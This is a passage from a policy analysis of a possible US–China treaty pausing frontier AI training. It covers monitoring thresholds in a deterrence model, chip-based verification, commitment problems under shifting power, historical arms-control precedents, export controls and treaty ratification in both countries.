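The leader first proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. The level, *m*, is the average number of findings per month that monitoring produces while one country is cheating. A finding is useful only if it arrives within the response window, *w*, the number of months the complying country has before the breakout becomes decisive. If a finding arrives in time, that country decides whether to restart its own programme. If none arrives in time, the breakout succeeds.

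The threat to restart deters cheating only if a country would gain by carrying it out. In Gan's example it would gain 0.4, because restarting leads to a race worth 1.0 and waiting is worth only 0.6. That gain is the country's recovered chance of strategic control, worth 1.2 after allowing for catastrophe, minus 0.8 for development spending and added danger.

The first bound comes from deterrence. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives within the window is *e*^(−*mw*). A cheat gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it doesn't, which makes cheating worth 1.0 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*) on average. Complying is worth 2.5. The cost of monitoring drops out of the comparison because both countries have already paid it. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if *e*^(−*mw*) is at most 1.5/2.2, which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The minimum level of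 monitoring is

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

With a 12-month window, monitoring that produces about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average, would catch a secret advance in time in only 32% of cases. It still deters cheating because a country caught cheating loses 1.5 compared with complying, while one that escapes detection gains only 0.7.

The second bound comes from voluntary entry. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so a country will accept the agreement only if 27*m* is no greater than 1.5, which gives

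*m* ≤ 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring needed is 0.032, below the 0.056 at which the agreement would stop being worthwhile, so an agreement is possible. Monitoring at the minimum level lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which takes away more than half of what it gains from the agreement.

For a rough comparison, the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for about 14 years when Pasechnik defected, or roughly 0.006 findings a month. If the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk counts as a finding, the first came after 49 months, or about 0.02 a month. Both rates are below Gan's minimum for a 12-month window. One programme is far too little evidence for an estimate, but it suggests that intelligence agencies without inspectors could fail to meet even Gan's modest standard.

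### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader, but would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. About 81% of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which slows as the gap closes. Once both countries have paused, the gap stays the same, but companies keep installing chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that compute, the total computing capacity available, doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and needs less time to catch up.

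| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Findings a month needed | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The two bounds meet when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's window falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but its burden on each country would exceed the agreement's benefit. By month 24 each would get 0.70 under the agreement and 1.0 by racing, so both would rather race, even though neither had cheated and the visible gap between them had not changed.

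How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the price of monitoring. If the price halves, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. If the price doubles, the critical window rises to 13.79 months, which is longer than the window on the first day, so no agreement is possible.

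A slow response also uses up part of the window. Gan's last date, month 18.9, assumes that a government restarts as soon as it learns of a violation. A one-month delay in restarting moves the last date to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Judging by the windows in the table, a delay of three months, the notice many treaties require for withdrawal, would move it to about month 7. A government that needed more than about five months to restart could not support the agreement even at the start.

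Washington might well be slow to respond to a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since Washington publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not leave the treaty until 2019. The American response to an illegal training run might be faster, because American companies would be pressing for permission to restart their own training.

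To make the agreement last longer, negotiators could require inspectors to work faster as the pause went on, or limit the number of new chips each country installed. The chip limit would address the cause directly but also restrict permitted uses of AI. Gan also considers requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research and checking that they do it. In his example, this reduces the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6, and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

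### How far the numbers can be trusted

Modest changes to the assumed payoffs or price of monitoring can eliminate the result. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring one at the start would require ln(3.0/1.5)/12, or 0.058, findings a month. That is slightly more than the countries would pay for, so the agreement could never begin. The model is therefore stronger evidence that the time available to respond can shrink than that an agreement would last 19 months.

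Monitoring that is only just sufficient to deter cheating is also a weak safeguard. It makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% with a 12-month window, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they would pay for. Even if they spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. A government that thought its rival might miscalculate or gamble would have good reason to demand more monitoring.

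Monitoring also doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both race. If Washington expects Beijing to cheat, then at the minimum level of monitoring, complying is worth about 0.73 to Washington. This is the probability-weighted average of 1.0 if it discovers the violation in time and 0.6 if it doesn't. Cheating is worth 1.0. Monitoring can therefore support restraint between governments that expect it of each other, but it doesn't ensure that they will expect it.

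Gan counts the follower's breakout as decisive once it passes the leader's frozen level. But in his simulation, even if the leader kept waiting until the scheduled restart, it would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts in every field. His window matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or coercion. He also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If growing compute shortens that period too, and a leader's breakout needs 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, the agreement can last only until month 12.4.

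The more dangerous a race would be, the less credible the threat to restart is. The payoffs assume a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80%. At that risk, a leader that discovered a violation would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4. If the simulated risk of a race is only 28%, restraint is worth so little that the agreement ends at month 0.1.

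Gan acknowledges that his price for monitoring covers only resources, not the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Coe and Vaynman set the cost of inspectors at zero, because inspection budgets are usually negligible beside the costs of arming and war. If they are right about the budgets, the price Gan assumes may be far too high, and the need to protect secrets would be what limits monitoring. Suppose each country loses secrets worth a further 0.5 by opening its data centres. The gain left to pay for monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the critical window rises to 10.3 months, and the agreement ends just before month 6.

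The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real findings may look more like Sverdlovsk, where Moscow offered an innocent explanation that outsiders took more than a decade to refute. A complying government might destroy an agreement its rival was keeping if it restarted on weak evidence, but it might run out of time to respond if it waited for proof.

### What inspectors could check

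Most detailed proposals for verifying an AI treaty begin with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones that few companies can make. Under Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, each country would declare its computing capacity, let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, and confine training runs to audited sites. Gan uses the plan as his example but treats whether such checks would work technically as a separate question.

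Counting chips at a declared site is the easiest part of verification. Inspectors could compare the machines in the building with sales records, deliveries and electricity use. To find undeclared chips, Scher and colleagues would use the same records along with intelligence reports, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would also track newly made chips from the factory. Their approach is weakest for chips sold before tracking began, because inspectors would have to use incomplete records to work out where those chips went.

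The treaty's limit on training determines how thorough the search for violations must be. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetical operations and allowing no more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, or their equivalent outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two to five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the permitted clusters pose little threat. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would cost about $31 million and reach the limit in two to four weeks. A higher limit would force a cheating country to hide a larger, more visible cluster, but it would also permit more capable models.

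Inspectors would also have to learn what known chips were being used for. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to distinguish training new models from using existing ones. They expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first, the kind of access that most endangers model weights. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later take over much of this monitoring. Like the INF sensor, such a device could in principle show whether a chip had been used within the rules and reveal nothing else.

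These devices are still a proposal. Aarne and Petrie warn that existing security features, designed for ordinary commercial threats, would often not withstand a determined government. Each country would also suspect the other of building in a backdoor. One solution is to fit two security processors, one from each side, and have the chip lock itself if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, inspectors who tested one in every 1,000 finished devices would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. That could protect against large secret training runs, which need many chips, but a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

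Research on better algorithms may be the hardest activity to monitor. It can reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, so a training run below the ceiling could eventually produce a model that the ceiling was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would prohibit some of this research and rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect violations. Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, yet the convention had been in force for 14 years before one of them reached the West and exposed it. A secret group working on algorithms might need only a few dozen people and could operate without an unusual building or power supply that a satellite could detect.

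## Unequal rivals and shifting power

Even if inspectors caught every violation, the United States and China would join an AI treaty from unequal positions, because American companies build the strongest models. A mutual accession condition ensures that the treaty binds both countries from the same day, but the gap between them on that day may suit one much better than the other. A government that expects to be stronger in two years has a reason to delay a treaty that preserves today's balance of power, and its rival has a reason to doubt any promises it makes in the meantime.

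### Why a stronger future undermines a promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon models two states that bargain while their relative strength is changing. Although each knows how strong the other is and what it wants, they may still fight over something both would rather divide, because the rising state cannot commit to not demanding more once it is stronger. Fearon writes that the declining state attacks early because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

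*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, the value the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose two patient states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance later. The declining state can expect 56 from fighting today, which is 70% of the remaining 80. If the declining state waits, the rising state can expect 48 from a later war and will accept no less. That would leave the declining state with at most 52, so it fights today.

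Both states would have done better with a permanent split of 60 for the declining state and 40 for the rising one, which could expect only 24 from a war today. But the rising state would break that deal as soon as it could get 48 by fighting. If its chance of winning never rose above 50%, it could not get more than 40 by fighting, so the deal would hold.

The same reasoning applies without a war. Powell finds it in studies of coups and of politicians who shield a policy from their successors. In both cases, someone uses temporary strength to lock in a gain, at some loss to everyone. For a country ahead in AI, the equivalent of fighting is refusing the treaty and racing while its lead lasts.

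According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* in Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. In their account, a state chooses whether to build up its power, and it would not try if its rival could see the attempt and would attack to stop it. Wars therefore come from uncertainty about whether an attempt is under way. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Power in AI also comes from choices, such as buying chips and training models, so inspections could reassure a rival that a feared shift is not happening. Between two nuclear powers, however, a threat to attack data centres is hard to believe. If the threat doesn't deter the follower from building openly, Fearon's commitment problem returns.

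*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use far superior AI to threaten their survival. A promise made now would have to bind a much stronger country later. A financial penalty that looks severe today might be trivial after years of AI-driven growth, and other governments might no longer be able to punish a broken promise. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it was dominant and then break its promise. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival doubts that such dominance is possible or would last, because partial reassurance may then be enough.

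Their argument counts against any treaty in which one side restrains itself now in return for later benefits. If Washington asked Beijing to accept permanent second place and promised to share the gains from advanced AI, Beijing would have to trust an American government that no longer needed its cooperation. A limit on acquiring power is more credible than a promise not to use it. Fearon notes that a rising state can even gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, because doing so removes its rival's reason to attack.

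### What a leader and a follower would accept

Gan's payoff formulas can show how unequal expectations affect the decision to join. With the same values as before, a country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe (90% under restraint) times (1 + 4 × its share of control), minus 0.8 for racing or 0.2 for restraint.

Gan gives each country the same share of control whether it races or holds back. Suppose instead that the leader expects 80% of control from a race, while the follower expects to catch up and win 60%, compared with the 20% it would have if a freeze fixed today's gap. The shares the two governments expect from a race add up to 140%, so at least one government is too optimistic, as governments in a race may well be.

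| | Race, 40% risk | Race, 15% risk | Restraint, equal shares | Restraint, today's gap frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader expecting 80% from a race | 1.72 | 2.77 | 2.50 | 3.58 |
| Follower expecting 60% from a race | 1.24 | 2.09 | 2.50 | 1.42 |

If a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, the leader's expected payoff from racing is 0.6 × 4.2 − 0.8, or 1.72. Restraint with equal shares is worth 2.5, so the leader joins the treaty. At a 15% risk, racing is worth 2.77, so the leader stays out. The decision switches at a risk of about 21%. Two American presidents who agreed about China's strength could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagreed about how dangerous the technology was.

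The follower would accept equal shares whether a race carries a 15% or a 40% risk. A freeze would give the follower 1.42, which is better than a race with a 40% risk (1.24) but worse than one with a 15% risk (2.09). The follower prefers the freeze only if it thinks the risk of a race is above about 35%. The leader favors the freeze at any level of risk, because it keeps its 80% share and avoids most of the danger.

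The two governments might still find a division between these extremes. At a 40% risk, any treaty that gave the leader between 28% and 85% of control would leave both better off than racing. At a 15% risk, the range shrinks to between 57.5% and 61.4%, and below a risk of about 13% it disappears. Warnings about AI risk can therefore widen the range of treaties that both would prefer to racing, as well as make a deal more urgent, if both governments believe them.

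Reaching a division in that range would be difficult even if both governments wanted one. Suppose they settled on 60% for the leader and 40% for the follower, which now has 20%. No treaty clause can transfer a share of strategic control. The leader could promise to share technology after the pause, but it would still be ahead when it restarted its own programme and would have less reason to keep its word. If it shared the technology first, the follower might use it to leave the treaty in a stronger position, so each side would want the other to concede first.

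Aarne and Petrie find that a side with an 80% chance of winning a race may still gain by joining an agreement. In their base case, with winning worth 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, that side would get 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement, so it would stay out. It would join if the risk were above about 17%, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39. They call such values plausible, and add that the weaker side could offer concessions to persuade a reluctant stronger side to join. They say less about how the weaker side would know that the stronger side would honour the agreement after receiving those concessions.

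An unequal division also makes cheating more tempting for the side with the smaller share. That side gains less from the agreement, so it has less to lose by breaking it and will pay less for monitoring. Gan's agreement can last until month 18.9 if control is split evenly, but only until month 10.8 if the leader's share is 55% and month 2.9 if it is 60%. A leader that insists on a larger share could therefore get a treaty that soon collapses.

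### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend heavily on what researchers measure. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It combined results from many tests into a single scale and measured how long a Chinese model took to match the best American score.

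Stanford University's 2025 AI Index instead compared ratings from a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model's rating was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher in February 2025. People may struggle to tell two good answers apart, though, so the votes can show near equality while harder tests still show a gap of several months.

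The gap in computing power is wider. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity in the large AI computing clusters Epoch tracked, and China had about 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

None of these figures covers models released in the second half of 2026, and all the model comparisons leave out unreleased systems. Gan's six-month lag comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leader would be four to eight months ahead and that the follower would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so it is not a further measurement.

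An American official looking at the chips could expect the US lead to grow, while a Chinese official looking at the models and at China's own chipmaking efforts could expect to catch up. Both could therefore be reasonable in holding the incompatible expectations in the worked example. A joint assessment of the gap might narrow the disagreement, but each side would have reason to mislead the other. The leader might exaggerate its lead to discourage its rival, and the follower might hide its progress to avoid tighter chip controls.

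### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed by five naval powers on 6 February 1922, set unequal limits on their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It would take effect only once all five had deposited their ratifications, so none could be bound alone. France, which resented its low allowance, did not approve it until the summer of 1923, and the treaty took effect on 17 August.

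| Power | Capital-ship limit, tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had in effect proposed a freeze, under which the powers would stop building at once and base their limits on the fleets they already had. Japan's naval planners wanted 70% of the American tonnage, because they thought an attacking fleet would need a large superiority to win after crossing the Pacific. Tokyo accepted 60%. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegation and knew Japan would settle for that if pressed.

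In return, the United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in many of their Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. This made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan, so Japan was safer with a fleet 60% as large than the ratio alone implied. Both sides could check the concession fairly easily because fortresses are hard to hide.

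The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, supported the 60% ratio because he expected Japan to fall further behind without it. The navy was already taking about a third of the national budget, and the United States could outbuild Japan several times over if Congress chose to pay. The follower in the worked example, by contrast, expects to catch up. Another naval officer, Katō Kanji, thought that 60% left Japan exposed, and officers who shared his view gained influence over the next decade.

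By the early 1930s Japan had built nearly everything the naval treaties allowed it, while the United States was well below its limits. The actual balance was therefore better for Japan than the official ratio, but the ratio had become a national grievance. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, civilian politicians lost much of their power to resist the navy. In talks in 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, and both countries refused. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

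The treaty's terms said that if one of the five powers withdrew, the treaty would end for all of them, so none would remain bound after another left. The long notice period also gave the others time to prepare, but neither provision could make Japan want to stay.

Japan's departure only partly supports Fearon and Powell. Its industry had not caught up with America's, and domestic politics probably mattered more than any real change in power. Leaving also eventually worsened Japan's position. Congress approved a huge naval expansion in 1940, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American fleet in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. That prospect was one reason Japan attacked before the new ships were ready, a decision that fits the theory much better than its departure does.

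The treaty limited battleships for more than 13 years despite its unequal ratios. A follower in AI could build up its strength much faster than a naval power could, so it might change its mind about an unequal ratio sooner, and the leader would have far less than two years to respond.

### The demand that China join nuclear limits

Since 2019 the United States has tried to bring China into nuclear limits that had applied only to the United States and Russia. China refused from the start. In July 2020 Fu Cong, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said that China would be happy to take part the next day if the United States came down to China's level. China then had roughly 300 warheads, while the United States and Russia had around 6,000 each, counting retired ones awaiting dismantling.

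The treaty at stake was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Late in 2020 the first Trump administration sought a short extension with Russia alone. In 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years without China. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits.

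As New START neared its end, Putin offered to keep observing its main limits if the United States did too. Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from a group that campaigns for arms control. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "We'll just do a better agreement" days before the treaty expired in February 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

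The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026) reports that on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House repeated the call for three-way talks. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement set no limits and described no steps toward setting them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

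China may have softened its position slightly. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. But Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Beijing still insists on those cuts. Trump's account supports Kang. He told Fox News that morning that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. After the summit he told Reuters that giving up half of 4,000 weapons was "hard to do psychologically", according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026).

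Washington wants limits soon and Beijing prefers to delay them because China's arsenal is growing. Kang estimates that China has more than 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile in 2023. A freeze at these levels would leave the United States with about six times as many warheads as China. By 2030, if the American stockpile stayed the same, it would have fewer than four times as many. If Washington also gave up 2,000, it would have only 1.7 times as many.

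China may have other motives for refusing. Whatever ratio the treaty set, inspections would be more dangerous for China than for the United States or Russia, because a small arsenal depends more on secrecy. The refusal fits the power-shift theory but doesn't show that an expected shift in power is the main cause of the refusal.

Because Washington insisted on Chinese participation, it ended up with no limits on Russia or China. Supporters of the demand can reply that a treaty with Russia alone would have restricted American forces while China's grew, and that Russia had already suspended inspections. But the United States could have accepted Putin's offer for a year or two while it pressed China. The case suggests that a government should be careful about making a rival's entry a condition for keeping existing limits, because the rival then loses little by refusing and may even benefit.

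A common ceiling might be easier for China to accept than a freeze. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could therefore agree to that limit and give up almost nothing, but the limit would do little at first to slow its build-up.

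Negotiators would face the same choice over AI. If a treaty capped training runs at the largest size American companies had already reached, those companies would have to stop there, while Chinese developers could continue until they caught up. A freeze on each country's current capabilities would instead preserve the American lead. The cap would favour China and the freeze would favour the United States, even if each took effect only once both countries had joined.

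### Chip controls in the bargain

Relaxing export controls on advanced chips is the most obvious concession Washington could offer in return for Chinese restraint. It is also unusually difficult to trade, because chips affect the balance of power that the treaty is meant to settle. Fearon describes a similar difficulty over territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. The two countries went to war, although both had wanted to avoid it.

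Powell explains that such concessions can work if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side can then make a series of them without either side ever having enough reason to fight. The danger is a single concession that changes the balance sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass. This favours relaxing chip controls in stages over lifting them all at once.

Gan estimates that the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, would add 1.3 months. If the follower instead had as much computing power as the leader, but was still six months behind and drew no ideas from it, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Washington could perhaps allow modest chip sales, but equality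 in chips would make the rest of the treaty much harder to enforce.

In the same model, American companies could gain more time by guarding their research. Halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower adds 2.9 months, more than twice the gain from the hardware restriction. This result depends on how much the follower learns from the leader, which Gan infers from the assumed lag and catch-up time rather than measuring it directly. If China relies more on its own research, chips matter more and Washington gives up more by selling them.

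Both governments already treat export controls as bargaining tools. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. That December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Neither government obtained any restraint in AI in return for these concessions. The American concessions also weaken Washington's argument that its controls protect national security and are not negotiable, and each chip sale it permits for other reasons leaves it with less to offer in exchange for a training ceiling.

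A working treaty would make the chip controls less valuable to Washington. If inspectors could confirm that Chinese data centres were not training forbidden models, extra chips would mainly serve permitted uses. China would gain computing power for its economy with less strategic harm to the United States than without a treaty. That harm would grow again if the treaty collapsed, because the chips would still be in China and its developers could use them in the race that followed.

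The order of concessions would therefore be hard to settle. If Washington lifted the controls when the treaty took effect, Beijing could stockpile chips and then withdraw. If Beijing had to comply for years first, it would be relying on a later American president to keep a predecessor's promise. Delivering chips in small batches to inspected data centres, each after a period of confirmed compliance, would limit what either side could lose at one time. The exchange would still be uneven, because Washington can restore a restriction overnight but cannot easily recover chips it has already sold.

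## Ratification and withdrawal in Washington and Beijing

In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but the president alone can withdraw from it. In China, the same small group of leaders decides whether to join and whether to leave. A treaty therefore faces fewer obstacles in China, but the United States also gets fewer public signs of how firmly the Chinese government supports it.

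### How the United States joins and leaves

Under the US Constitution, the president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty. After the vote, the president still decides when to sign and deposit the instrument of ratification.

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by concluding an executive agreement, which binds the country internationally just as a treaty does. Some rest on the president's own powers or on existing law. Congress approves others by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. A ceiling on AI training would probably require action by Congress. A federal statute bars the government from agreeing to militarily significant limits on armaments except by treaty or act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether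 training runs count as armaments, but the president would still need legal power to stop private companies from training models.

The US Constitution does not mention withdrawal from treaties. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced the end of the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of his recognition of Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to withdraw. Later presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2, and the INF Treaty, which it had approved by 93 to 5.

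### How China joins and leaves

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and abrogate treaties. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months, while the full congress meets once a year. China's cabinet, the State Council, submits the treaty to the Standing Committee for a vote, and the state president then ratifies it. A 1990 law requires this procedure for several kinds of treaty, including those that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council can approve less important agreements itself.

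The Communist Party leadership normally decides whether to ratify a treaty before the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress votes. When the leadership has doubts, it tends to put off the vote, as it has with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 and has never ratified.

Leaving would be just as simple for the leadership, but Beijing might prefer to stay in a treaty and dispute what it requires. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the 1984 Joint Declaration with Britain on Hong Kong no longer had any practical significance, and Britain replied that it was still legally binding. If Beijing made a similar claim about an AI treaty, Washington would find it harder to respond than to a formal withdrawal, because no notice period would start and no release clause would apply.

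The party can also order developers to stop training, and it does not need to win a court case first. It has less control over local officials. After Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Provinces that compete for data centres might shield a favoured AI company in the same way. If Washington then detected a violation, it would have to work out whether the central government had cheated or a province had disobeyed orders.

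### Whether a hard ratification makes a promise more credible

Beijing can learn a lot about American opposition to a treaty because senators debate in public, cast recorded votes and publish their conditions, but it cannot know who will be president in six years. The Chinese leadership may stay in place for many years, but the Standing Committee debates in private and its votes are usually lopsided, so Washington can learn little from a vote about how strong the opposition is inside the party or the armed forces. Penalties against a well-connected developer would be better evidence of Chinese support for the treaty than the vote.

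A president who spends months winning over 67 senators shows that he values the treaty and that its support extends beyond his own party. If each presidential election had a 30% chance of producing a president who would withdraw, the treaty would have a 49% chance of surviving two elections. If wide support in the Senate reflected wide support in the country and cut that risk to 10%, the treaty's chance of survival would rise to 81%. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found in 2019 that American agreements approved as treaties tend to last longer than executive agreements. That fits the argument, although presidents may send the Senate the agreements that already have the most durable support.

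The difficulty of ratifying a treaty could also make it hard for the United States to rejoin one after leaving. A later president can quickly rejoin an executive agreement, but might need another two-thirds vote in the Senate to rejoin a treaty. Scholars disagree about whether the Senate's original consent would still be valid.

### The Byrd-Hagel resolution and Kyoto

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree limits on greenhouse gases, the Senate passed a resolution stating what it would require of any agreement. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting. The resolution's main sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

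In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the U.S. Senate resolved that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that set new limits for developed countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The resolution lists China first among its examples of developing countries. The Senate also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

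The resolution rejected a sequence that governments had accepted in Berlin in 1995, when they agreed to exempt developing countries from new commitments in this round of talks. The State Department planned to discuss limits for those countries only after Kyoto. *Senate Report 105-54* (1997) describes an American proposal to involve them "without requiring binding emission reductions". The senators feared that American industry would accept limits first and that China might never accept any.

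The resolution had no legal force, but a president who needed 67 votes could hardly ignore it. President Bill Clinton pledged that October that the United States would accept no binding obligations in Kyoto unless key developing nations "meaningfully participate". The Kyoto Protocol nevertheless set the United States a target of 7% below its 1990 emissions and set no target for China. The administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* reports that the administration's position was not to submit it until developing countries also made commitments. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States.

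China ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002. If the Senate had asked only that China join, Beijing would have met the condition without accepting any limit on its emissions. A mutual accession condition in an AI treaty could fail in the same way if Beijing joined with a ten-year exemption for its own developers, or if the treaty counted only the kinds of chip that American companies use. The condition would have to specify which duties bind both countries and from what date.

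It is hard to say how far the exemption for China explains the American refusal, because senators who wanted a wider climate treaty and senators who opposed any costly limit could both vote for the resolution. It is impossible to tell from the 95 votes how many senators would have approved a protocol that bound China. The unanimous vote did not win concessions from Beijing. At Kyoto, China and other developing countries opposed even an article on voluntary commitments. China's emissions per person were then about a seventh of America's, and it argued that the countries that had caused most of the warming should act first. But the senators were right to expect China's emissions to grow rapidly, and it became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide about nine years after the vote.

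### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Senate faced the same question about an arms treaty that spring. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy their stocks. It was due to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, which Hungary deposited on 31 October 1996. Governments therefore knew six months ahead that the convention would start on 29 April 1997.

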